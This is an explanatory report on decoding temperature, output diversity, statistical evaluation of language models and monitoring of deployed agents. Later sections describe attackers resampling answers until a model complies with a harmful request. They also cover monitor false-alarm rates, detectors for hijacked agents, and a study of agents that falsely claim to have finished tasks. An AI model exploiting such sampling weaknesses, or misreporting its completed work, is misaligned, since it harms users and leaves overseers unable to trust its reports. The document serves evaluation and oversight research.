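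The breakdown depends on which tokens the decoder allows as well as on the temperature. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* reports an experiment in which agents built on Qwen3.5 tried to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. At T = 2, agents using top-p, top-k or Top-H sampling fixed none, while agents using top-nσ fixed between 46 and 62 per cent, depending on the group of 100 bugs. Top-nσ keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. Like min-k, it keeps the same candidates at every temperature. Even a very high temperature can therefore be harmless if it only evens out the odds among good candidates.

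### Whether a sharp boundary separates the two

The figures in the table rise quickly but smoothly between T = 1 and T = 1.5. Some researchers argue that real models change more abruptly, as a magnet does when it loses its magnetism at a particular temperature. Physicists call such a change a phase transition. Strictly, a phase transition requires some measured quantity to behave in a singular way, for example by jumping, in the limit of an infinitely large system, so a rapid change in a finite text doesn't prove that one has occurred.

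Most of the evidence concerns how much information one word gives about a later word. In an ordered phase, such as text that repeats forever, this information levels off at some value as the words get further apart. In a disordered phase, it decays exponentially. At the critical point between the two phases, it follows a power law, which falls much more slowly. If the information halves every 10 words, it is 512 times smaller at a distance of 100 words than at 10, whereas under a power law with an exponent of 1 it is only 10 times smaller.

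*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) summarises reports of transitions in real models. In 2023, Bahamondes reported that GPT-2 began to behave deterministically at a temperature of about 0.1. Nakaishi and colleagues labelled the parts of speech in texts from GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open research models, and found signs of a critical point between temperatures that give repetitive text and those that give incoherent text. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) places the change at a temperature of about 1 and argues that natural language lies close to the critical point.

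*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), however, reports rapid changes in a small Pythia model's output at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. The paper suggests that the second is better described as a crossover, a gradual change from one kind of behaviour to another. A much simpler program that drew words according to their overall frequency, ignoring context, showed the same kind of change, so this change can't be a sign of anything special about how the model handles language.

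Kühn and Rosenow wanted to know how much of the evidence could arise without a trained model. They built an artificial language in which one symbol at the top of a tree produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on for ten levels. The bottom row is a text of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 16. Because they knew all the rules, they could calculate the exact probability of every next token, apply a temperature to those probabilities and generate texts.

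The information that one token gave about another fell with distance as a power law at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature reduced this information and made it fall faster, but the change was smooth. The information never levelled off, as it would in an ordered phase, and never clearly switched to exponential decay. Other versions of the language, including some that forbade certain combinations of symbols, gave the same result.

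This happens because doubling the distance between two tokens typically adds two links to the path between them in the tree, one up and one down. In a simplified version with two symbols, if the correlation across one link is q, two extra links multiply the correlation by q². The information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so each doubling multiplies the information by q⁴, or about 0.41 for q = 0.8. Because this factor is the same at every doubling, the information follows a power law, whatever the value of q.

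Kühn and Rosenow's result shows that hierarchical structure can produce a power law by itself, so a model that reproduces the approximate power law in human writing isn't necessarily near a critical temperature. They don't rule out a transition in real models, which have larger vocabularies and learn dependencies that a fixed tree can't represent. They also measured only pairs of tokens, whereas the studies of GPT-2 and Pythia used other statistics. For now, a developer has no general boundary to rely on and needs to find the temperature at which a particular model's output starts to break down.

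### Consistency is not accuracy

Between the two extremes, the effect of temperature varies greatly from model to model. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, gave models two classification tasks and ran each three times at every setting. The first task used descriptions of app updates, and the second used customer reviews, each of which could belong to several of nine categories. The consistency rate measures how far the three runs agree.

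| Model and task | Consistency at T = 0 | Consistency at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, app updates | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Mistral Large, app updates | 0.973 | 0.828 |
| Mistral Large, reviews | 0.911 | 0.611 |

The size of the top answer's lead could explain the difference. Suppose a model chooses between two categories and gives one of them a probability of 0.999 at T = 1. At T = 1.5 it picks that category 99 per cent of the time, and three runs all give the same answer 97 per cent of the time. If the probability at T = 1 is only 0.9, three runs at T = 1.5 all give the same answer 54 per cent of the time.

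Lowering the temperature did little to make GPT-4.1 more accurate. Nowak and colleagues measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1, averaged over the categories, that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. On the app updates, GPT-4.1 scored 0.657 at T = 0, 0.638 at 0.5, 0.636 at 1 and 0.650 at 1.5. Its consistency was about 0.97 at every temperature, so it must have made mostly the same mistakes on every run. A user who got the same label from three runs would have learned little about whether the label was right.

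At T = 2, the models often strayed so far from the required format that the researchers couldn't identify the labels. Nowak and colleagues recommend a temperature of 0.5 or less when the output must follow a strict format or be reproducible. That makes sense for sorting texts, where randomness brings no benefit, though the reason is better consistency rather than much better accuracy.

The maximum setting also depends on the provider. Nowak and colleagues say the range is usually 0 to 2 but Claude's stops at 1, so Claude's customers couldn't use the settings where these problems were worst. France and Albinsson multiplied their temperatures by 0.75 for Mistral's model because its effective upper limit was lower. A setting of 1.8 in their results was actually 1.35 for Mistral.

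### Style changes less than expected

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested whether temperature has a clear effect on style in English and Czech, as we might expect if it controlled creativity. They gave models the first 500 words of texts by people and compared each continuation with what the person had written next. They used a standard method from linguistics that counts features such as past-tense verbs and pronouns and combines the counts into scales, including one that runs from narrative to non-narrative writing.

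The study found no systematic difference between T = 0 and T = 1. In English, the same model usually had a similar profile at both settings, while different models from the same company often did not. One exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo. When used to continue text directly instead of replying in a chat, it imitated English style very well at T = 1 but was the second worst of all at T = 0.

The comparison also leaves out some of the largest effects. At T = 0, several models repeated one Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely, so the researchers had to exclude them at that setting. They also didn't test temperatures above 1. Their result shows that temperature had little consistent effect on style among models that produced usable text at both settings, though the ideas in those texts could still have differed.

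*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) also found that temperature had little effect, in this case on the entropy of whole texts. Eighteen models wrote essays about countries, apples, animals and other subjects. For the Mistral models, the estimated entropy rose only from 0.450 at T = 0.3 to 0.475 at T = 1, while a collection of American writing had an estimated entropy of 0.716. This is weak evidence, because the method uses at most six characters of context, and thousands of essays written to one formula would probably be more uniform than a mixed collection anyway. At T = 1.5 the method gave negative values, which are impossible for this kind of entropy.

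### When the answers are too alike

Some researchers use language models to simulate opinion surveys, where too little variety is a serious fault. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They told it to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or conservatives, and collected 500 answers to each question. When it answered as a liberal, all its valid answers were the same for 17 of the questions.

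Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 increased the average variance of the answers only from 0.068 to 0.078, still below the variance of real respondents' answers. The answers became somewhat more like people's, but more of them were invalid. Williams and colleagues didn't test temperatures above 1, which might have added more variety, presumably with more invalid answers.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports an even smaller effect in a model with 70 billion weights that researchers had trained further on answers to the same survey. Moving from greedy decoding to T = 1 changed 3.7 per cent of its predictions and raised a measure of their spread from 0.50 to 0.51. This experiment also tested no temperature above T = 1.

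If the answers hardly vary even at T = 1, the lack of variety must already be in the model's own probabilities.

### How post-training narrows the choice

Post-training, which turns a model into an assistant, makes its outputs less varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models before and after this training. The assistants' stories varied much less in meaning, and larger assistants generally produced less variety than smaller ones.

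Training on preferences could be one cause. If people slightly prefer one kind of story, training can keep raising its probability until the model almost never writes any other kind. Suppose a model initially chooses between two ideas with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and training moves these to 99.9 and 0.1 per cent. At T = 1.5, the second idea appears only 1 per cent of the time. Restoring the original odds would take a temperature of about 17. The decoder would apply that temperature to every token in the story, and in the earlier table most tokens were already unsuitable at T = 2.

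Temperature also can't correct a wrong ranking. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that applying a temperature to whole answers leaves the set of possible answers and their order unchanged. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer tea and 40 per cent coffee, but a model outputs "coffee" 90 per cent of the time and "tea" 10 per cent. At a temperature of about 5.4, it outputs "coffee" 60 per cent of the time and "tea" 40 per cent, so its answers are as varied as people's but still favour the wrong drink.

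Researchers disagree about which part of post-training reduces the variety of outputs. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* attributes the loss to the training objective. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, greatly reduced the spread of answers, while two other methods that used the same pool of survey respondents barely changed it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training, covering 13 models and 15 tasks, and found that a method's effect can depend on the data used earlier. These results are compatible if both the method and the data matter, but they don't give developers a simple rule for which method to avoid.

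The Olmo study also tested whether the chain-of-thought format makes answers more alike. It attributes the loss of variety to the model's weights rather than the format, so telling a model to skip its reasoning probably wouldn't restore the variety.

Different companies' models may also become similar in style. Milička and colleagues found that most of the models they tested changed English texts in similar ways, making them more informational and spelling out references instead of using words like "here" and "then". Models without assistant training often came closer to human style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest in English. But assistant training may not be the only cause. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, and the researchers point out that it was built before developers began training on text written by other language models.

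### Changing the prompt or asking for several answers

Changing the prompt changes the probabilities themselves, so it can make an idea likely that would stay rare if only the temperature were raised. France and Albinsson compared the two approaches using six models, five prompts and temperatures from 1 to 1.8, with 173 replies for each combination. Their basic prompt asked for descriptions of a city. A longer one told the model to be creative and to consider the city's attractions, sights and events.

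The longer prompt raised the entropy of the words by about 1.0 bit. Entropy rose by about 0.9 bits per unit of temperature, so the whole range tested added only about 0.7 bits. The comparison slightly overstates the prompt's effect because the prompt also made replies about 18 words longer, and longer replies have room for more different words. Another version of the prompt included ten replies from real students. It made the model's replies less than two words longer but still raised the entropy by 0.8 bits, so length can't explain most of the gain.

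More varied words didn't always mean more varied ideas. France and Albinsson examined replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave at T = 1.8 to a prompt that also told it to sample from all possible responses. By their measures, the replies were about as diverse as the students'. But much of the variety came from compound adjectives such as "wallet-emptying" and "gumbo-scented", while the students' variety came more from the subjects they mentioned. The test combined a high temperature with a richer prompt, so it doesn't show which of them produced the adjectives.

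Prompts can also reduce variety. When Williams and colleagues told Phi-3 which group to represent, its answers varied less than when they gave it no identity. A version trained on posts by members of each group gave more varied answers, often more varied than real people's. It also gave more invalid answers for nearly every group.

Asking for several answers in one reply lets the model see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested this along with other ways of prompting for stories. With the other methods, variety fell as the Llama assistants got larger, but with this one it didn't. Even so, with every method, the assistants' stories remained much less varied than those of the same models before post-training.

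## Whether to test one answer or the spread of answers

Anyone who tests a language model has to decide how many answers to collect for each prompt. Collecting a single greedy answer takes the least computation. If the software also keeps the order of additions fixed, another laboratory with the same weights and hardware can rerun the test and get the same score, which makes results easy to check and compare. *Stochastic CHAOS*, a January 2026 paper that replies directly to Thinking Machines Lab, objects that a model is a probability distribution over many answers. It argues that a single greedy answer misrepresents the model by hiding both abilities and dangers.

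The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Thinking Machines Lab's fix to the arithmetic works at any temperature. With such software, a laboratory can draw 16 answers at T = 0.7 using seeds 1 to 16 and publish the seeds, so that anyone with the same set-up can reproduce all 16. *Stochastic CHAOS* also recommends fixed seeds and a fixed number of samples, and accepts exact repeatability for debugging, audits and checking that an update hasn't broken anything. The two sides still disagree about whether one greedy answer per prompt is enough.

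### How far to trust the paper's numbers

*Stochastic CHAOS* reports results for classification, summarising, reasoning and safety, but some of them don't appear to be ordinary measurements. The caption of its reasoning table refers to "simulated values", the caption of its main safety table refers to "our simulations", and the caption of a plot of accuracy against number of samples includes the word "Placeholder". The list of models includes a version of Llama 3 with 7 billion weights, a size Meta never released.

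Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. The text says extra samples improved the best models' summaries by 10 to 13 points, but the table shows gains of 16 points for Llama 3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B. On harmful requests, the paper says many models reach a failure rate of 10 to 30 per cent with 16 or 32 answers per prompt, but all seven models in its table already reach at least 28 per cent with eight.

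These problems don't refute the paper's argument, much of which is arithmetic that anyone can check. But it is safer to treat its results as illustrations than as evidence of how large the effects are.

### Luck with questions and luck with answers

A test score depends partly on which questions the testers happened to choose and partly on which answers the model happened to give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard sampling theory to such scores so that researchers can state how precise they are. Suppose a test has n questions, drawn independently from a large pool, and the model answers each one K times. The standard error is the typical distance between the test score and the score the model would get on the whole pool:

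SE = √[(V_q + V_a / K) / n]

Here V_q is the variance of the model's chance of success across questions. V_a is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over the questions. For a question the model gets right with probability p, the variance between answers is p(1 − p). K divides only V_a, so collecting more answers per question reduces the error from randomly sampling answers but not the error from the choice of questions.

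Suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of success on half the questions in the pool and a 50 per cent chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 70 per cent, V_q is 0.04 and V_a is 0.17.

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 |
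| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

With 100 questions, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, however many times the model answers each one. For the same number of answers, asking new questions is better than repeating old ones. Repeating them makes sense when good questions are scarce, as in a competition with 30 problems.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove this uncertainty. If the greedy answers are right on 70 of the 100 questions, every rerun on repeatable software gives 70 again. V_a is zero, but each question's chance of success is either 0 or 1, so V_q rises to 0.21. The standard error is still 4.6 points, the same as for one sampled answer per question, but rerunning the test doesn't reveal it.

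Repeated answers are also less useful when they vary little. For example, GPT-4.1's labels hardly changed between runs in Nowak and colleagues' study, so more runs would have told them very little about its accuracy on other app updates.

If a developer only wants to know whether an update changed a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, V_q doesn't contribute to the standard error, because the questions aren't a sample from a larger set. In the example, ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the standard error from 4.1 points to 1.3.

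Comparing two models on the same questions gives part of this benefit, because both face the same easy and hard ones. Suppose each model had the success rates in the example and gave ten answers to each of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores would be 3.4 points if they answered separate sets of questions, and 1.8 points if they answered the same set and the same questions were hard for both.

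### Letting the answers vote

Sampling also lets a system combine several answers into one. In majority voting, or self-consistency, the model works through a problem several times and the software returns the most common final answer. This requires some randomness, because greedy decoding would give the same answer every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* credits the method to Wang and colleagues, who reported large gains on mathematics problems.

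Voting can correct greedy decoding when the correct label has several wordings. Suppose a model judging a negative review writes "positive" with probability 0.4, "negative" with probability 0.3 and "unfavourable" with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding returns "positive". If a program counts "negative" and "unfavourable" as the same label, that label has a probability of 0.6, and a vote will usually return it.

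With two possible labels and a 60 per cent chance that each sample is right, a majority vote of 9 samples is right 73 per cent of the time, and a vote of 99 about 98 per cent. If each sample has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the votes are right 27 and 2 per cent of the time, because voting favours the most common answer even when it is wrong. *Stochastic CHAOS* is therefore wrong that accuracy can approach 100 per cent for any success rate between 30 and 70 per cent. With two labels, this happens only above 50 per cent. With three or more, it can happen at a lower rate, provided each wrong label is less likely than the correct one. The paper's formula also counts an 8–8 tie as correct, so random guessing between two labels would be 60 per cent accurate with 16 votes.

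In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the questions from four standard tests of language understanding in three ways that should not have changed the answers. They then divided the average accuracy on the rewritten questions by the accuracy on the originals. When GPT-4o's answer was chosen by a vote among ten samples at a temperature of 0.7, this ratio was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for one greedy answer. Most other models showed a similar difference, though for three of them greedy decoding did slightly better on one test.

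A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. A model that scores 90 per cent on the original questions and 72 per cent on the rewritten ones has a ratio of 0.8. If voting lowered the first score to 80 per cent and left the second unchanged, the ratio would rise to 0.9.

In a second experiment, models labelled the sentiment or sarcasm of reviews and Reddit comments after seeing a few examples. For most models, a vote among 16 samples was 8 to 22 points more accurate than one greedy answer, but for Llama 3 70B the best gains were only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. Gains were small when nearly all the samples had the same label or the labels were almost evenly split, and largest in between, as we would expect from the arithmetic of voting.

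If these figures are reliable, voting improves such systems. The greedy score is still the relevant one for a product that gives its customers one greedy answer, because the voting score describes a different system that needs more computation.

### Counting a success in any of several attempts

Some users can recognise a correct answer. For example, a programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run automatic tests on each and keep one that passes. For such users, the appropriate measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

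A tester could estimate the success rate p from n samples and calculate 1 − (1 − p)^k, but on average this gives too low a figure. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a better estimator in 2021 for testing models that write code:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here c is the number of correct samples, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Any k of the n samples are a fair set of k attempts, so averaging over all such groups gives an unbiased estimate. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 groups, of which 56 contain no correct sample. The estimate is 78 per cent, compared with 67 per cent from the simpler formula.

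The best temperature tends to rise with k. Suppose a test has one easy question and one hard one. At a low temperature, the model answers the easy question correctly on 90 per cent of attempts and the hard one on 1 per cent. At a higher temperature, these rates are 60 and 10 per cent.

| Attempts allowed | Average pass@k, low temperature | Average pass@k, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
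| 10 | 55% | 83% |
| 100 | 82% | almost 100% |

With one attempt, the higher temperature loses more on the easy question than it gains on the hard one. With ten, the model almost always solves the easy question at either temperature, so the higher temperature does better because it gives the model a better chance of solving the hard one at least once. This advantage disappears if the temperature is so high that the text becomes incoherent. A claim that one model is better than another at pass@100 may therefore depend on whether the testers chose a suitable temperature for each.

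*Stochastic CHAOS* uses measures of this kind to argue that greedy decoding conceals abilities. On three reasoning tests, it counts a question as solved if any of 16 samples has the right answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill scores 67 per cent with greedy decoding and 82 per cent by this measure, and Llama-3.1-8B scores 62 and 73. But one of the three tests consists of yes/no questions, and 16 coin tosses would include the right answer to such a question more than 99.99 per cent of the time. On these questions, the measure can't distinguish a model that sometimes reasons correctly from one that guesses.

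The summarising experiment has a related weakness, because it used the same scores to choose summaries and to decide whether they were acceptable. Each model wrote eight summaries of a news article that had to meet requirements on matters such as length and style, and a program chose the one with the best scores. The share of acceptable summaries rose from 48 to 64 per cent for Llama 3 and from 30 to 35 per cent for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. This shows that better summaries were sometimes available. However, one of the scores compared each summary with one written by a person, and a real system would need another way to find the better summaries, since a user who already had a human-written one wouldn't need the model.

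### When one harmful answer is enough

An attacker can regenerate the answer to a harmful request until the model complies. If each answer independently has probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is 15 per cent for q = 1 per cent and k = 16. The greedy answer to the same prompt may be harmless every time, in which case a greedy test would miss the risk. This is the strongest argument in *Stochastic CHAOS*, and it doesn't depend on any of the paper's experiments.

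The paper also gives failure rates for seven models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and the table shows four of those models. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the lowest average rate of harm per sampled answer that is compatible with the rate for eight answers, assuming that repeated answers to a prompt are independent.

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of 8 harmful | Lowest possible rate per sampled answer |
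|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 4.0% |

The comparison changes both the decoder and the number of attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers from a single sample could be anywhere from 4.7 per cent, if every prompt carried the same risk, to 32 per cent, if 32 per cent of prompts always produced harm and the rest never did. The low end is below the greedy rate. The table doesn't give the rate for one sampled answer, so it's unclear how much of the increase comes from sampling and how much from having eight attempts.

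*Stochastic CHAOS* also concludes that greedy testing misses more of the risk in more capable models. Its measure is the share of the eight-answer failure rate that greedy testing misses, which is 45 per cent for Mistral-7B and 89 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. But for both models, 25 per cent of all prompts get a harmless answer under greedy decoding and at least one harmful answer in eight samples. The share missed is higher for DeepSeek-R1-Distill because it has far fewer greedy failures. It is safer than Mistral-7B by both measures in the table, although a greedy test exaggerates the difference.

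Sampling also makes a pass-or-fail verdict less stable. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 5 per cent of the time, and a laboratory passes it if ten sampled answers are all harmless. The model will pass 60 per cent of the time. Two laboratories that run this test with different seeds will reach opposite verdicts 48 per cent of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. A greedy test on repeatable software would give both laboratories the same verdict, but it would not measure the 5 per cent rate. Reporting the number of harmful answers and a range for the true rate shows the uncertainty that a single verdict leaves out.

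In one of the paper's examples, the greedy answer to a prompt was harmless but 3 of 16 answers were harmful. That gives an estimate of 19 per cent, but it is very rough, with a standard 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 46 per cent. Even at 4 per cent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 attempts is nearly even, so testing only the greedy answer would still miss a substantial risk. The paper suggests that 32 samples are enough for a "sharply concentrated" estimate and supports this with a general inequality. For 32 samples, however, that inequality only shows that the chance of an error above 10 percentage points is at most 105 per cent, which is true of any probability.

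### Testing at one temperature and using another

A test can mislead even with many samples if customers use different settings from the testers. Suppose that at some point in a reply, a token that leads to harmful text has a probability of 1 per cent at T = 1, and the only other possible token is harmless and has a probability of 99 per cent. The table shows the probabilities calculated with the temperature formula.

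| Temperature | Chance in one run | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1% | about 29,400 |
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 2 | 9% | over 99.9% | 32 |

A company that tested this prompt 100 times at T = 0.5 would almost certainly never see the harmful token, but a customer who set the temperature to 2 would get it about once in every 11 runs.

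Testing at a high temperature isn't always the cautious choice. If there are two possible tokens and the harmful one has a probability of 60 per cent at T = 1, it appears in 69 per cent of runs at T = 0.5 and in every run under greedy decoding. A high temperature can also produce so much nonsense that dangerous outputs become less frequent.

Rules that remove unlikely tokens matter as much as the temperature. With top-p set to 0.9, the decoder would keep only the 99 per cent token in this example and never draw the harmful one. The sampled tests in *Stochastic CHAOS* mostly used this setting, so they could miss some of the rare outputs that, according to the paper, greedy testing hides.

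When testers can see the probabilities, they can calculate how a new temperature would affect any single token without drawing more samples. This is much harder for whole replies, because changing one token can lead to text that the original test never produced. The dependable solution is to test with the settings customers will use and, if customers can change them, at the highest and lowest values allowed.

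### Behaviour too rare to appear in the test

A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 independent runs (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A test with no failures therefore supports only an upper limit on the failure rate. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3/n, so 300 such runs support a limit of about 1 per cent. If the model then handles 10 million similar requests, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 100,000 failures. Testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure to support a limit of one in a million.

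The runs must also be independent, and repeated answers to the same prompt usually aren't. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts always trigger a failure and the others never do. A test with 300 different prompts misses the problem only 5 per cent of the time. A test with 30 prompts and ten answers to each also has 300 runs, but it misses the problem 74 per cent of the time because the extra answers add no new prompts. If the failure is instead a rare draw that is equally likely on every prompt, the two tests are equally good. Testers seldom know in advance which case applies, so they have reason to vary the prompts as well as the seeds.

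When direct testing would take too many runs, researchers can try to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce a given behaviour. Most of these probabilities may be tiny, but the largest one tends to grow as the number of prompts increases. This growth was regular enough for them to forecast risks for many times more prompts than they had tested.

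The method fits a straight line to the most dangerous prompts after taking logarithms twice. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with a probability of 0.03 per cent, and the logarithm of the highest probability halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 1,000 prompts then has a probability of 1.7 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 has a probability of 36 per cent. If the logarithm shrank to 60 per cent of its previous size at each step instead of 50, the last figure would be 17 per cent. A small error in the line can therefore halve or double a distant forecast, and the line is fitted to only a handful of extreme prompts. The forecast also assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers have good reason to use different ones.

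Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study small transformers that always choose the most probable token, so only the input is random. They estimate how often a randomly drawn input will make the model choose a particular rare token. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having favoured them. If the search makes such inputs 1,000 times more common than normal, each one counts for a thousandth as much. Another approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity or logits and extrapolates to values extreme enough to produce the token.

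Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary random sampling. But importance sampling can badly underestimate the risk if the search misses a class of dangerous inputs. The experiments also used small models and inputs from a precisely defined distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of requests that a commercial assistant will receive. These estimates can help a company decide where to look for failures, but they are a weak basis for claiming that failures will be rarer than one in a million.

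### What a test report should state

A score such as "82 per cent accurate" or "no harmful answers" means little without the settings used in the test. The table uses invented entries to show what another laboratory would need to check or reuse a result.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decoding | T = 0.7, then top-p of 0.95 |
| Samples | 500 questions, 8 answers to each |
| Scoring | Average of single answers, with no voting or selection |
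| Seeds | 1 to 8 for every question |
| Prompt variants | 5 wordings, with a score for each |
| Serving set-up | Model version, software version, number format, type and number of GPUs, batch size, batch-invariant mode on |
| Uncertainty | 95 per cent interval for new questions of the same kind |

The table should include the serving set-up even for greedy tests, because Yuan and colleagues found that it can change a reasoning model's score. When a commercial provider doesn't disclose these details, testers can at least report the dates of the runs and any system fingerprint, and repeat part of the test on another day.

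According to the author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), papers should also state which sources of variation their error bars cover, how the bars were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. In the earlier example, a bar that covered only repeated answers to 100 fixed questions would be much shorter than one that also covered the choice of questions, though both could be labelled "± one standard error". Under the same checklist, authors should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. If 2 of 100 answers are harmful, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.7 to 4.7 per cent. An interval designed for small counts runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, so the symmetric one also understates how high the true rate could be.

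*Stochastic CHAOS* recommends publishing all the sampled answers to each prompt where possible, and showing how scores change with the number of samples. Doing so would settle many of the disputes about its own results. With eight recorded answers per prompt, readers could calculate the single-answer rate, pass@k and the result of a vote, then choose the measure that fits how they plan to use the model. For harmful material, a laboratory could publish the verdicts and withhold the text.

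## What monitoring can rest on when outputs cannot be foreseen

Testing ends when a model goes into use, but new prompts keep arriving, so an overseer has to judge outputs that nobody could have listed beforehand. Most of these outputs will be harmless, which makes the rare harmful ones hard to find, even with a monitor that rarely makes mistakes.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 outputs. A monitor, which could be another language model, flags 99 per cent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million outputs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 102 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all.

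The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's precision:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

π is the share of outputs that are harmful, r is the share of harmful outputs the monitor flags, and f is the share of harmless outputs it flags. When π is tiny, f matters far more than r. Raising r to 100 per cent would add one real alarm per million outputs, while cutting f to 0.01 per cent would remove about 9,900 false alarms, after which roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

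The base-rate fallacy, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) discusses for monitors of language models, is judging a detector without considering how rare its target is. For example, the best monitor in *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that overstep their instructions, caught 95.4 per cent of such agents and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the others. Because 8.1 per cent of the test cases were real violations, 60 per cent of its alarms were correct. If violations occurred in 1 case in 10,000 and the two rates stayed the same, fewer than 1 alarm in 500 would be correct.

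*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this problem for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one 88 per cent of the time. Its threshold was meant to catch 80 per cent of attacks. When 2 per cent of runs were attacks, only 7.6 per cent of its alerts were real, and at an attack rate of 0.1 per cent the figure would be 0.4 per cent. At the 2 per cent rate, the share of real alerts fell from 11.7 per cent when all the harmless runs were ordinary to 3.9 per cent when they were all difficult cases.

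Companies can reduce false alarms by checking every alarm with a second monitor. To detect misuse of its models, for example, OpenAI uses a fast classifier followed by a slower model that reasons about what the classifier flagged. If a second monitor had the same error rates as the one in the first example and made its mistakes independently, 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But the second monitor will often flag the same harmless outputs as the first, so the improvement is probably smaller.

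An output can also misrepresent what the system did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report completing a task when they haven't. In one set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents made such false claims in between 3 and 48 per cent of failures, depending on the type of task. Language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting these claims, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many for the same amount of human checking. When more is at stake, the paper recommends comparing the transcript with the actual state of the system. For example, if an agent claims to have refunded an order, the payment database will show whether it did. This is much better evidence than the agent's message, but someone has to define what a correct result looks like first.

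### What to record for a replay

Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer, and the company has kept only the message that started the conversation. Sending that message again may well produce a different result. Before issuing the refund, the model had also read the company's instructions, later messages and database search results. If it was sampling, a rerun draws new random numbers. Even at temperature 0, other customers' requests may shift the logits slightly, and the provider may have updated the model since. The company therefore can't conclude from a successful rerun that the mistake was a fluke.

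| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every input token, including hidden instructions and search results | Rebuilds what the model read |
| Every output token, including any reasoning | Allows investigators to recompute each step |
| Temperature, rules for removing tokens, their order, and the seed | Rebuilds the random choice |
| Exact model version | Identifies the weights |
| Probabilities of the chosen token and its closest rivals | Shows how close each choice was |
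| Software, number format, GPUs and batch | Helps explain small differences in the logits |
| Files and databases before each action | Allows an agent to restart from the same situation |

The company should save tokens as well as text, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

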